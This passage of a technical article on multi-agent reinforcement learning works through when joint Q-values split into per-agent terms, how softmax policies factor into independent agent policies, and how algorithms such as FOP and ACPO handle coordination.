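Q = r₁ + γ M r₁ + γ² M² r₁ + …,

where Mᵗr₁ is the reward that agent 1 can expect t steps ahead. The proof shows that each of these expectations depends only on z₁.

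Take any function f(z₁) and average it over the next joint pair:

(M f)(z₁, z₂) = Σⱼ xⱼ [ Σ_{z₁′} Aⱼ(z₁′ | z₁) f(z₁′) ] × [ Σ_{z₂′} Bⱼ(z₂′ | z₂) ].

The last bracket equals 1, because the probabilities in each row of Bⱼ add up to 1. That removes z₂ and leaves a function of z₁, which we can write as Āf, where Ā = Σⱼ xⱼAⱼ. Starting from f = r₁, one step gives Ār₁. This is again a function of z₁, so a second step gives Ā²r₁, and so on. Adding the discounted steps gives a function Q₁(z₁) that solves

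Q₁ = r₁ + γ Ā Q₁.

The same argument for agent 2 gives Q₂(z₂), and the joint Q is their sum.

Ā is a proper transition matrix even if some weights are negative. If f is 1 at one pair and 0 elsewhere, the calculation shows that Ā(z₁′ | z₁) is the probability that agent 1's next pair is z₁′, so it cannot be negative. Each term of the sum is therefore the solution of an ordinary one-agent problem. For the two robots above, two matrices with 16 entries each replace the one with 256.

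### What the condition says about each agent

The proof used only one property of M. If we add up the probabilities over everything agent 2 might do next, what remains for agent 1 does not depend on agent 2's current pair:

Σ_{z₂′} M(z₁′, z₂′ | z₁, z₂) is the same for every z₂.

The probability of an agent's next state and action may depend on its own current state and action but not on the other agent's. The two agents' next state-action pairs may still be correlated.

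This property is equivalent to the linear-combination condition, and a tool from Chen and Peng's second proof shows why. To decide whether M is a linear combination of product matrices, they describe the orthogonal complement of the set of such combinations. It consists of all test matrices whose entrywise product with every product matrix sums to zero.

One such test compares two current pairs of agent 1, z₁ and y₁, while agent 2 is at z₂. For a chosen next pair z₂′ of agent 2, the test puts +1 on every entry of row (z₁, z₂) that takes agent 2 to z₂′, −1 on the matching entries of row (y₁, z₂), and 0 elsewhere. Applied to a product of A and B, it gives B(z₂′ | z₂) − B(z₂′ | z₂) = 0. Applied to M, it gives the change in agent 2's probability of reaching z₂′ when agent 1's current pair changes from y₁ to z₁. These tests, together with the ones that swap the agents' roles, span the whole complement.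 So if M passes all of them, it is a combination of products, with weights that sum to 1 because each row of M sums to 1. Passing all of them is also exactly what the plain reading requires. For the two robots with four pairs each, the tests amount to 72 independent equations, 36 per robot.

Physicists had proved the same equivalence while studying experiments in which separated observers each choose a measurement and record an outcome. They call the outcomes non-signalling if no observer's choice affects the probabilities of what the others see. Al-Safi and Short (2013), in *Simulating all non-signalling correlations via classical or quantum theory with negative probabilities*, show that outcome probabilities are non-signalling exactly when they are a combination of products with weights that sum to 1 and may be negative. This is the condition on M if we treat each agent's current pair as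 its choice of measurement and its next pair as the outcome.

The plain reading also gives a direct proof without matrices. If the probabilities of agent i's next pair depend only on its current pair, then agent i's pairs form their own Markov chain. The joint chain is then called lumpable, because merging all joint pairs that share the same zᵢ still gives a Markov chain. The expected discounted total of rᵢ therefore depends only on the smaller chain's starting point, zᵢ. Summing over the agents gives the split for any number of agents.

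### Why the condition is necessary

Suppose the split holds for every choice of rewards, and set agent 2's rewards to zero. Agent 1's rewards r₁(z₁) then produce a Q-value Q₁ that depends only on z₁. The Bellman equation gives r₁ = Q₁ − γMQ₁, so different reward functions produce different Q₁. The map from r₁ to Q₁ is therefore a one-to-one linear map from the space of functions of z₁ to itself. If that space is finite-dimensional, the map is also onto, so every function of z₁ is the Q₁ of some reward function.

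In particular, some reward gives a Q₁ that is 1 at a chosen pair z₁\* and 0 at all others. For this Q₁, the average MQ₁ is the probability that agent 1's next pair is z₁\*. By the Bellman equation, this average equals (Q₁ − r₁)/γ, which depends only on z₁. Agent 2's current pair therefore has no effect on the probability that agent 1 reaches z₁\*. Since z₁\* was arbitrary, the same is true for every next pair of agent 1. The argument also holds with the agents swapped, so M passes all the tests and is a combination of products.

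The words "for every choice of rewards" and the requirement that γ be above zero are both necessary. If all rewards are zero, Q is zero and splits whatever the dynamics. If γ is zero, Q equals the immediate reward, so it also splits automatically. In a less trivial example, two robots push each other around the floor but earn rewards only for their battery levels. If each robot's battery depends only on its own actions, and it chooses those actions by looking only at its battery, the joint Q for these rewards splits. The system is still entangled, because Q would not split for a reward for standing in a particular place. Entanglement therefore means that Q fails to split for some decomposable reward, but Q may still split for the reward a designer cares about.

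### Terms that include another agent's rewards

The copying lamps are entangled, since lamp 1's next setting depends on lamp 2, but their joint Q was still a sum of per-agent terms. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires Q₁ to come from agent 1's rewards alone. In the lamp example, only lamp 1 produced a reward, yet robot 3 had the largest weight in the sum, so its term did not come from its own rewards. The door where each press adds one half to the chance of opening is another such case.

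Chen and Peng themselves give, in an appendix, an entangled system whose joint Q still splits once each term may depend on both agents' rewards. A simple system of this sort has a robot 2 that never moves and a robot 1 that goes to wherever robot 2 stands. If the rewards depend only on position and γ = 0.9, then

Q(s) = r₁(s₁) + r₂(s₂) + 9 r₁(s₂) + 9 r₂(s₂).

The 9 is γ/(1 − γ), the total discount weight of all later steps. The sum is agent-separable, but robot 2's term contains 9r₁(s₂), which is robot 1's discounted future reward at robot 2's position.

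The argument from the necessity proof gives the exact condition for this looser kind of split as well. We only have to replace "functions of z₁" with "sums of functions of one agent's pair each". Every decomposable reward is such a sum, and if every such reward also yields a Q of the same form, then the map from rewards to Q-values again reaches every such sum. It follows that M turns sums into sums. Hence the joint Q is agent-separable for every decomposable reward, with no restriction on where the terms come from, exactly when

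P(zᵢ′ | z) = Gᵢ₁(zᵢ′ | z₁) + … + Gᵢₙ(zᵢ′ | zₙ)

for each agent i and each of its possible next pairs. The functions G need not be probabilities. In the unentangled case, agent i's probabilities contain only the term for agent i itself. The copying lamps need two terms, because the probability that lamp 1 is on next is half its own current setting plus half of lamp 2's. The lamps that stay on only if two are on fail, as a product of two settings is not a sum.

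In an unentangled system, each agent can learn its term from its own rewards and experience. If the system satisfies only the looser condition, an agent that learns from its own rewards misses part of its term, as robot 2 would at the door.

### Coupled agents need not be entangled

Two agents are coupled if they are not independent. This is a much weaker condition than entanglement. Chen and Peng illustrate the difference with an example in which one random draw at each step decides which of two agents is active, so the agents are coupled but not entangled.

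Suppose two robots share a loading bay that has room for one. Robot i has an endless supply of parcels, each worth vᵢ, which is either 1 or 3. At every step, one robot uses the bay and earns the value of one parcel. The value vᵢ is robot i's local state and never changes, so neither robot's transitions depend on the other's state or action. Let aᵢ be 1 if robot i uses the bay and 0 if it waits.

If a fair coin assigns the bay, the robots' actions are perfectly correlated, since robot 1 waits exactly when robot 2 loads. M is therefore not a product. It is the average of two products, one in which robot 1 loads next and robot 2 waits, and one with the roles reversed. Each robot has a probability of ½ of loading at the next step whatever the other's parcels are worth, so the system is unentangled. With γ = 0.9,

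Q(s, a) = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + 4.5v₁ + 4.5v₂.

Now keep the same bay and robots, but always give the bay to the robot with the more valuable parcels, and toss the coin only if there is a tie. Robot 1's next action then depends on v₂, and from the next step on the team earns max(v₁, v₂) per step:

Q(s, a) = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + 9 max(v₁, v₂).

| Parcel values v₁, v₂ | Future value if a coin assigns the bay | Future value if the better parcel goes first |
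|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 3 | 18 | 27 |
| 3, 1 | 18 | 27 |
| 3, 3 | 27 | 27 |
| Mixed difference over v₁ and v₂ | 0 | −18 |

The environment is the same in both columns. The second policy earns more because it compares the robots' states, and this comparison makes its Q-values inseparable.

For independent transitions, Chen and Peng prove that it is enough for each agent's own action probabilities to depend only on its own state. Within that limit, the agents may correlate their choices freely. Gardiner, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rank the ways agents that cannot communicate might do this. The smallest class contains policies in which each agent randomises on its own. The next classes are policies with shared randomness, such as the coin at the loading bay, then policies in which the agents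 measure entangled quantum particles, and then all non-signalling policies. Each class is strictly larger than the one before, and the class of all joint policies is larger still.

If each agent acts on its current local state, the policies in the first four classes all satisfy Chen and Peng's requirement, because they are non-signalling, meaning that no agent's observations influence the probabilities of another's actions. So with independent transitions and a decomposable reward, the joint Q splits even for agents that coordinate through quantum entanglement, because they are not entangled in the Markov sense. Under these conditions, only a policy that passes information between the agents can prevent the split.

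The split can still be exact when the policy passes information from one agent to another, if that information doesn't depend on what the first agent did before. Suppose each of two robots has a light that turns red or green by a fresh coin toss at every step. Robot 1 works and earns 1 when both lights are green, and otherwise rests and earns nothing. Its action depends on robot 2's light, but the probability that it works at the next step is ¼ whatever the robots' current states and actions are. At γ = 0.9, the joint Q is therefore 1 + 2.25 if robot 1 works now and 2.25 if it rests, so it depends only on robot 1's action.

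Unlike Q^π, the state value V^π does not split here. It is 3.25 if both lights are green and 2.25 otherwise, so its mixed difference over the two lights is 1. Chen and Peng remark that a split of Q carries over to V, but this requires each agent's action probabilities to depend only on its own state. V^π averages Q^π over the policy's actions, so if the policy depends on both lights, the averaging makes robot 1's term depend on both lights too.

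### Why some mixtures need negative weights

The word "entanglement" comes from quantum physics. Gardiner and colleagues call a joint quantum state entangled if it is not a mixture of product states with non-negative weights. Chen and Peng's definition has to allow negative weights, or it would give the wrong answer, as an example with two lamps can show.

At each step, the two lamps' new settings match, unless both lamps are on now, in which case they differ. Each lamp comes on with probability ½ whatever the current settings, so the plain condition holds and every decomposable reward splits. For example, if lamp 1 earns 1 whenever it is on, its term is 4.5, plus 1 if it is on now.

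No mixture with non-negative weights can reproduce the behavior of these lamps. Such a mixture amounts to choosing at random among fixed rules, each of which determines each lamp's next setting from that lamp's current setting alone. Any such rule therefore makes the lamps differ for an even number (0, 2 or 4) of the four combinations of current settings. The required pattern has them differ for exactly one combination, so every rule gets at least one combination wrong. A mixture of rules must then also get some combination wrong part of the time, whereas the actual lamps always follow the pattern.

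This becomes possible with a negative weight. Suppose one fair coin flip sets both lamps, except that a lamp may reverse the result if it is currently on. There are four variants, in which neither lamp, only the first, only the second, or both follow this reversal rule. In all four, each lamp on its own is still equally likely to be on or off next.

| Variant | Weight | Same, if both are off now | Same, if only lamp 2 is on now | Same, if only lamp 1 is on now | Same, if both are on now |
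|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lamp reverses | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp 2 reverses | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp 1 reverses | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both reverse | −½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entries are the probabilities that the lamps come out the same, and the bottom row is the pattern we wanted. Physicists call this pattern the Popescu–Rohrlich (PR) box, and Chen and Peng use the same matrix to show that negative weights can be necessary. *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (2011) gives the PR box as an example of non-signalling correlations that quantum mechanics does not allow. The lamps' values therefore split exactly even though the lamps are more strongly correlated than any entangled particles.

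With three or more agents, the linear-combination condition is still sufficient for the split but no longer necessary. Chen and Peng prove that it is necessary only for two agents, and an example with three lamps shows that the proof cannot extend to three. Suppose lamps 1 and 2 each come on with probability ½, and they come out the same if lamp 3 is on now and different if it is off. Lamp 3 never changes. Each lamp's own next setting depends on no other lamp, so the joint value function splits for every decomposable reward. But the next settings of lamps 1 and 2 together show whether lamp 3 was on. By Al-Safi and Short's theorem, a combination of products for three or more parties requires that no group's joint outcome depend on anyone outside the group, so these dynamics cannot be written as one. The plain condition remains exact because it considers the agents one at a time, as a decomposable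 reward does.

### Evaluating a policy and finding the best one

The results above concern the value of a fixed policy. The best policy for the loading bay serves the more valuable parcels first, and the table shows that its Q-function, the optimal Q, is not agent-separable, even though the transitions are independent, the reward is decomposable and the coin policy's Q splits exactly. The proof that the optimal Q separates for robots in separate rooms fails here because it replaces the best joint action with each robot's own best action. Both robots' own best action is to load, but the bay has room for only one.

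*Reachability-Certified Subteam Decomposition for Locally Interacting Multi-Agent MDPs* (2026) gives the conditions for that step when agents work in several teams. The transitions must be a product across teams, no reward may depend on more than one team, and each team must be free to choose its actions whatever the others choose. A shared limit on actions, like the single bay, is enough to make the step fail. Evaluation can tolerate such a limit, because the coin respects it at every step without passing information between the robots.

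Reinforcement learning alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and the bay example shows how the improvement step can destroy the split. Suppose the team evaluates the coin policy correctly, learns the exact sum v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + 4.5v₁ + 4.5v₂, and then picks the joint action with the highest value. Only one robot can load, so the team picks the one with the larger vᵢ. This new policy compares the parcels, so the next Q has a mixed difference of −18 and is not a per-agent sum. If the bay had room for both robots, each would maximise its own term by loading at every step, and the next Q would again be a per-agent sum.

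## Why does softmax selection give each agent a separate policy, and does the split survive learning?

At the loading bay, the improvement step always took the joint action with the highest value. Agents that are still learning usually leave something to chance, because an agent that never tries an action can't find out what it is worth. Softmax selection does this by giving every joint action the probability

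π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s).

Here τ > 0 is the temperature, and Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/τ) over all joint actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. At a high temperature all joint actions are almost equally likely, and at a temperature near zero the team almost always takes the best one. The formula gives a single probability distribution over the whole team's actions, but if Q is action-separable, each agent can draw its own action without knowing what the others drew.

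### The exponential of a sum is a product

Suppose Q(s, a) = f₁(s, a₁) + … + fₙ(s, aₙ). The exponential turns this sum into a product with one factor per agent. The normaliser adds up such products over every combination of actions, so it is a product too: Z(s) = Z₁(s) × … × Zₙ(s), where Zᵢ(s) is the sum of exp(fᵢ(s, b)/τ) over agent i's own actions b. Therefore

π(a | s) = [exp(f₁(s, a₁)/τ)/Z₁(s)] × … × [exp(fₙ(s, aₙ)/τ)/Zₙ(s)].

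When the joint Q-value is a sum of per-agent terms, the softmax over joint actions is a product of softmaxes, one over each agent's term, so the agents randomise independently. Moving a constant from one term to another doesn't change any agent's policy, because the constant cancels within each softmax.

Suppose two agents have two actions each, with terms (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the temperature is 1. Agent 1's normaliser is e + 1 = 3.718 and agent 2's is e² + 1 = 8.389. Their product, 31.19, equals the normaliser over the four joint actions, e³ + e² + e + 1. Agent 1 picks its better action with probability 0.731 and agent 2 with probability 0.881. If they choose independently, the best joint action has probability 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644, the same as under softmax over the joint actions, e³/31.19.

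For the converse, suppose the softmax over joint actions is a product policy. All its probabilities are positive, so we can take logarithms:

Q(s, a) = τ log Z(s) + τ log π₁(a₁ | s) + … + τ log πₙ(aₙ | s).

The first term doesn't depend on the actions, and each later term depends on only one agent's action, so Q is action-separable. Softmax over joint actions therefore gives a product policy in a state exactly when Q is action-separable in that state.

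For two agents, the mixed difference measures how strongly softmax ties their choices together. The same logarithms give

log [ π(a, b) π(a′, b′) / (π(a′, b) π(a, b′)) ] = (mixed difference of Q) / τ.

The door that needs two presses has a mixed difference of 9. At temperature 3, the joint softmax gives probability 0.870 to both robots pressing and 0.043 to each of the other three joint actions. Robot 2 presses with probability 0.95 if robot 1 presses and 0.5 if it doesn't, so robot 1's press multiplies the odds that robot 2 presses by e³, about 20. Two robots that choose independently can't reproduce this dependence.

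*Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) gives an exact identity of this kind for any number of action components. The Q-function behind a softmax policy is the sum of a term that depends only on the state, one logarithmic term per component, and an interaction term. The interaction term is the logarithm of the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the components' separate probabilities. It is zero everywhere exactly when the policy is a product of per-component policies.

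### The value of a state splits too

A learner also has to turn the Q-values of the next state into one number, the continuation value V. Three common rules for doing so all split when Q is a sum. In the example with terms (1, 0) and (2, 0), they give these values:

| Rule for the state's value | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of Q | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of Q under softmax | 0.73 | 1.76 | 2.49 |
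| τ log Z | 1.31 | 2.13 | 3.44 |

The maximum splits because the agents can maximise their terms separately. The average splits because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and τ log Z splits because Z is a product.

The last rule belongs to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which agents earn a bonus of τ times the entropy of their policy. Entropy measures randomness and is zero for a deterministic choice. The softmax policy maximises expected Q plus this bonus, and the maximum is τ log Z. In the example, the bonus is 0.95, the difference between 2.49 and 3.44. It also splits, into 0.58 for agent 1 and 0.37 for agent 2, because the entropies of independent choices add.

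### Learning that stays inside the class

Now assume a decomposable reward and independent transitions, and let the agents start from local policies that randomise independently, for instance uniformly. The joint Q of these policies is then agent-separable, with terms fᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ). Softmax over it gives agent i the policy

πᵢ(aᵢ | sᵢ) ∝ exp(fᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ)/τ),

which depends only on its own state. So the new joint policy consists of local policies again, its joint Q is agent-separable again, and the argument repeats for as many rounds as we like. With an entropy bonus nothing changes, since the bonus is just one more reward that splits into parts depending on one agent's own state and action.

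The same holds for algorithms that update value estimates without fully evaluating a policy. If V starts at 0, the first Q is the decomposable reward. Any of the three rules in the table turns it into V₁(s₁) + … + Vₙ(sₙ), and independent transitions turn that into an agent-separable Q in the next round. With greedy updates, if several joint actions tie for best, each agent has to break its own tie using only its own state, because a rule that depends on the joint state would pass information between the agents.

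A central learner with exact updates therefore goes through the same sequence of policies as n separate learners, each solving a one-agent problem with its own reward and the same temperature. The agents don't have to coordinate their learning and gain nothing from seeing each other's states.

### What takes learning out of the class

The induction needs each term to depend only on its own agent's state. It can fail if the reward is a sum of per-agent action terms but each term may use the full state. In the example of two robots with lamps in separate rooms, suppose collecting earns 10 only if both lamps are lit. At the second step, only robot 1's action matters, so the joint Q is action-separable and the robots have separate policies. But the value of that step depends on both lamps together. One step earlier, at a temperature near zero, switching on both lamps is worth 9 and every other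 joint action is worth 0, so the joint Q is no longer a sum of per-robot terms.

With additive transitions, every continuation value gives a Q that is separable across the agents' actions, even when each agent's term depends on the full state. Softmax therefore yields a product policy in every state and in every round. The learning problems remain coupled, though, because agent i's term contains the continuation value of the whole game, which depends on every agent's policy. Agent i also has to observe the full state to use its term.

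*Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) also gives an exact sum, in which each term depends on the full state and one action component, for problems that separate completely into independent subproblems. The formula also requires a condition on the policy, because it fails if robot 1 could always collect but does so only when both lamps are lit.

Coupled transitions can make Q inseparable immediately, as in the door example, but Q stays separable under some forms of coupling. When lamps copy a neighbour's setting half the time, the expected value of a sum over lamps after each step is another sum over lamps. The joint Q therefore stays agent-separable from round to round, and softmax keeps producing local policies, although a robot still can't learn its term from its own reward alone.

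A shared limit on actions breaks the factorisation in a different place, the normaliser Z. Only one robot can load at the loading bay, so Z has two terms and is no longer a product, even though the coin policy's Q is an exact sum. At temperature 1, a robot whose parcels are worth 3 gets the bay with probability 0.88 against a robot whose parcels are worth 1, and 0.5 against one whose parcels are worth the same, so its chance of loading depends on the other robot's state. Softmax makes the comparison between the robots less sharp but doesn't remove it, and the resulting future values have a mixed difference of −13.7, compared with −18 when the better parcel always goes first.

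A similar split holds for agents that learn from recorded data and try to stay close to it. *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a target policy that multiplies the probability of each joint action in the data by exp(Q/λ), where λ acts as a temperature. It proves that per-agent weighting recovers this target if Q is a per-agent sum and the data come from a product policy. Both assumptions matter; the second fails, for example, if the recorded robots took turns by tossing a shared coin. The robots then never both load in the data, but two independent policies that each load sometimes will sometimes both load.

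### Unequal temperatures and exploration by the whole team

If each agent i uses its own temperature τᵢ, the joint policy is still a product. For any common temperature τ, it equals the softmax at τ of a sum in which fᵢ has weight τ/τᵢ. These weights can change how the joint actions are ranked. The example below uses the terms (1, 0) and (2, 0) again, first with temperature 1 for both agents and then with agent 2's temperature raised to 4.

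| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Q | Probability, both at 1 | Probability, agent 2 at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better action | better action | 3 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| better action | worse action | 1 | 0.087 | 0.276 |
| worse action | better action | 2 | 0.237 | 0.167 |
| worse action | worse action | 0 | 0.032 | 0.102 |

In the last column, a joint action worth 1 is more likely than one worth 2. The best joint action is still the most likely, because each agent still ranks its own actions correctly. The closure argument also still holds, provided the learner evaluates the policies with the true rewards and doesn't treat the reweighted sum as the joint Q. However, the temperatures must not depend on the joint state. For example, if they fall as the team revisits a joint state, each agent's randomness depends on the other agents' states.

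Another common scheme, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. The joint policy is a product of per-agent policies if each agent draws independently, but not if a single draw decides whether the whole team takes a random joint action. For example, with two agents, two actions each and ε = 0.2, a shared draw makes both agents take their best action with probability 0.85. Each agent alone does so with probability 0.9, so a product policy would give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

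When transitions are independent and the reward is decomposable, the Q-values of this team-wide scheme nevertheless split exactly. Its transition matrix is 0.8 times a product in which all agents act greedily plus 0.2 times a product in which all act at random. The system is therefore unentangled, as in Chen and Peng's shared-randomness example, where one draw decides which agent is active. The Q-values even equal those of separate draws with the same ε, because each agent's own choice probabilities are the same. The data differ, however, because both agents try their worse action together in 5% of steps with the shared draw and in 1% with separate draws. This makes the shared draw better for finding interactions that a sum would miss.

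### Separate softmax policies when Q is not a sum

When Q is inseparable, agents that randomise independently can't play the joint softmax, but we can ask which product policy comes closest. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Measured from a policy π to the joint softmax, it equals

log Z − (1/τ) × [expected Q under π + τ × entropy of π].

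The closest product policy therefore maximises expected Q plus the entropy bonus among product policies. Hold everyone except agent i fixed. All that matters to agent i is then Q averaged over the others' actions, and the best reply is

πᵢ(aᵢ) ∝ exp( E[Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] / τ ),

where the expectation runs over the other agents' actual policies. The closest product policy must satisfy this equation for all agents at once. If Q is a sum, the average is fᵢ(aᵢ) plus a constant whatever the others do, so the equation has a single solution, the exact joint softmax. In general it can have several.

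A matching game shows how they arise. Two agents each choose left or right and earn 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. At temperature 0.25, the joint softmax gives each match a weight of e⁴ = 54.6 and each mismatch a weight of 1, so the agents match with probability 0.98, half the time on each side. Now let them randomise independently. If the other agent goes left with probability p, left is worth p and right is worth 1 − p, so the best reply is to go left with probability

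1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/τ)).

At p = ½ the reply is also ½, so at every temperature there is a fixed point where each agent goes left or right with equal probability, but the agents then match only half the time. At temperature 0.25 there are two more fixed points, where both agents favor left or both favor right, each with probability 0.979. The agents then match with probability 0.958, and these are the product policies closest to the joint softmax. To match this often, separate policies must favor one side, whereas the joint softmax gives substantial probability to both matching outcomes.

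| Temperature | Joint softmax matches | Best separate policies match | Number of fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1 |

The number of fixed points changes at temperature τ = 0.5. The slope of the reply at p = ½ is 1/(2τ), so a small lean to one side grows with each reply when τ is below 0.5 and dies out when τ is above 0.5. At temperature 0.6, separate agents can't settle on a side, although a single controller would choose matching actions 84% of the time.

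In *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) prove the averaged-softmax equation for team games with many states, where Q includes future entropy bonuses. The equation's solutions are logit equilibria of the team's game. In their algorithm, agents update one at a time, each responding to the new policies of the agents that updated before it. They prove that the team's objective never decreases and that the algorithm converges to a logit equilibrium.

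They also state that one pass of these updates yields the closest product policy, which can't be right in general. In the matching game at temperature 0.25, agents who start by choosing each side with probability ½ keep doing so, because each side is worth ½ to both. The objective then stays at 0.85, whereas it would be 1.01 if both agents mostly chose the same side and 1.18 under the joint softmax.

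A high enough temperature rules out multiple solutions. *Non-cooperative Multi-agent Systems with Exploring Agents* (Etesami and Straehle, 2020) studies softmax agents with their own rewards, in games where each agent's reward depends on the state and its own action. It proves that the solution is unique if no reward exceeds (1 − γ)²τ/(2γM) in absolute value, where M is the number of agents and τ is the temperature. For two agents, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, this requires a temperature of at least 360. If the matching reward arrives one step after the choice, so that it depends on the state the agents have reached, the solution is unique at any temperature of 0.45 or more, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but far stricter than this example needs.

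If Q is close to a sum, separate policies lose little. Suppose a sum matches Q to within δ for every joint action. The objective is expected Q plus an entropy bonus, so replacing Q with the sum changes it by at most δ for any policy. The per-agent softmax policies maximise the objective for the sum, so under the true Q they score at most 2δ below the joint softmax. Lee, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow*, prove a bound of 4δ, which is 2δ looser than necessary, plus a term for agents that only approximate their own softmax. In the matching game, the best sum is the constant ½, so δ is ½. Softmax over that constant makes each agent flip a fair coin, which scores 0.33 below the joint softmax, within the 2δ bound of 1.

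Their algorithm, SCOUT, learns from recorded data. Each agent first learns to imitate the data, then at run time draws several candidate actions and moves them towards higher values of its own additive term. SCOUT scored 16.1 on average across twelve StarCraft datasets, against 15.2 for the best competitor, and 82.1 against 76.4 across twelve robot-control datasets. Nobody has shown that the true joint Q is a sum in these tasks, so the results show that the approximation can be good enough for choosing actions, but not that δ is small.

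### FOP and the condition behind it

The softmax equivalence explains the main assumption of a well-known algorithm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FOP*, set out to break the optimal maximum-entropy policy of a team into individual policies, and proved that their factorised policies converge to the global optimum. The guarantee depends on a condition called individual-global-optimal (IGO), under which the optimal joint policy is a product of per-agent policies. If agent i has temperature αᵢ and the team has temperature α, this forces the joint Q into the form

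Q(s, a) = V(s) + Σᵢ (α/αᵢ) [Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Vᵢ(s)],

as Wang, Ye and Lu (2022), in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, point out. This is the reweighted sum from the table of unequal temperatures. So IGO looks like a statement about policies, but it holds exactly when the optimal maximum-entropy Q is action-separable. It is much stronger than IGM.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *ME-IGM* that maximum-entropy methods with separate policies implicitly restrict the joint Q to a sum of this kind. That follows if the product of the policies must equal the joint softmax. A method that only finds the closest product policy, like that of Liu and colleagues, can keep an unrestricted Q but gets a worse policy.

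Their test case is a one-step game with three actions, A, B and C. Both agents choosing A earns 8, exactly one choosing A earns −12, and anything else earns 0. FOP learned the payoffs correctly but gave A a probability of only 0.21 for each agent, so the agents choose the best joint action 4% of the time and earn −3.6 on average. A gets a low probability because its value is averaged over the other agent's actions. Against a partner who picks uniformly, A is worth −5.3 and B or C is worth −4. The learned probabilities are close to a fixed point of the averaged-softmax equation at a temperature of about 8.4. A joint softmax at that temperature would choose A and A 34% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues themselves report that FOP finds the optimum in a well-known matrix game. The averaged-softmax equation has several fixed points at low temperatures, so the starting point and the temperature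 schedule could both affect where an algorithm ends up.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to rank actions and set their probabilities in separate steps, where the per-agent terms had done both. A conventional algorithm such as QMIX learns per-agent scores that rank the actions, and a learned increasing function turns each agent's scores into softmax probabilities. Because the function is increasing, each agent's most likely action is always its top-ranked one. In the three-action game, their method put all its probability on A for both agents. Its estimated joint Q was right for that joint action but was between −28 and −32 for the four joint actions worth 0, so the method sacrificed accurate values to get the ranking.

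Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Flowing Faster to Coordinate*, combine an unrestricted joint Q with policies that randomise independently, each with its own temperature. They report returns up to 3.4 times those of competing methods on ten standard tasks. Their convergence theorem assumes that the best factorised policy is unique. In the matching game at temperature 0.25, settling on the left and settling on the right tie for best, so the theorem needs an extra condition, such as an action-separable Q, to guarantee uniqueness.

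### Policies that condition on other agents' actions

Wang and colleagues object to IGO itself. Their example is the matching game with more options. Two agents jointly control a point that can move to any of four goals, but it moves only if both choose the same direction. A central controller learned to visit all four goals, while FOP learned no meaningful behaviour, which Wang and colleagues attribute to independent agents failing to agree on a direction.

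Their alternative is to let the agents choose in order, with each policy depending on the actions already chosen. By the chain rule of probability, any joint policy is a product of such conditional policies. In the matching game, agent 1 tosses a fair coin and agent 2 copies the result with probability 0.98, which reproduces the joint softmax exactly. *Learning from Suboptimal Data in Continuous Control via Auto-Regressive Soft Q-Network* (2025) proves that, for the components of one agent's action, the conditional softmax policies multiply to the joint softmax and their advantages (values relative to the state's value) add up to the joint advantage. Every joint Q can therefore be written as a sum if each term may depend on earlier choices.

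How much an agent must know about the others depends on which agents interact. If agent 1 interacts with agents 2 and 3 but those two don't interact with each other, then agents 2 and 3 each need to see a₁ to compute their softmax, but not each other's action. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that policies with such limited dependencies can be globally optimal when the coordination graph has few links. If the graph has no links, no agent needs to see another's action.

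In practice, agent 2 often can't see what agent 1 is doing at that moment. Wang and colleagues answer that the team can drop the dependence after training without losing expected return, because for every joint policy there is a product policy with the same value in every state. In each state, the dependent policy's average Q lies between the smallest and largest entries of its joint Q table. Separate policies can reach both extremes and, by changing gradually from one to the other, every value between. If a product policy matches the dependent policy's average in every state, the dependent policy's values also satisfy the product policy's Bellman equation, so the two policies have the same values.

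The result concerns expected return, not entropy. In the matching game, two agents who both always go left earn as much as a pair who toss a shared coin and agree, but they never go to the other side. An article on AIhub similarly notes that individual policies can converge to an optimal policy, while policies that condition on earlier actions can also learn several modes of good behaviour.

Agents can still fail to find the good product policy. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents earn 5, 10 or 20 for agreeing on A, B or C and −20 for disagreeing. Both agents start with a probability of 0.6 on A. Independent updates and alternating updates both ended with both agents choosing A. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues also ended there at temperature 1, but at temperature 5 both agents chose C. If B and C split the remaining starting probability evenly,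 A is worth −5 on average at the start and C is worth −12, so an agent with a low temperature moves further towards A. Exact softmax replies from the same start still end at A at temperature 5 and move to C at 10, so the temperature at which the outcome switches seems to depend on details of the algorithm.

ACPO lets each agent condition on the action probabilities of the agents before it instead of on their actual actions. An agent that knows the state and its teammates' policies can compute these probabilities without communication. In the three-option game, agent 1 can then evaluate switching to C while accounting for agent 2's reply, which is also C. The pair reached C and C from any start. The agents still draw their actions independently, so ACPO improves the search among product policies but doesn't extend it to other policies.

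## Which equilibria follow from separable Q-values, and are they good ones?

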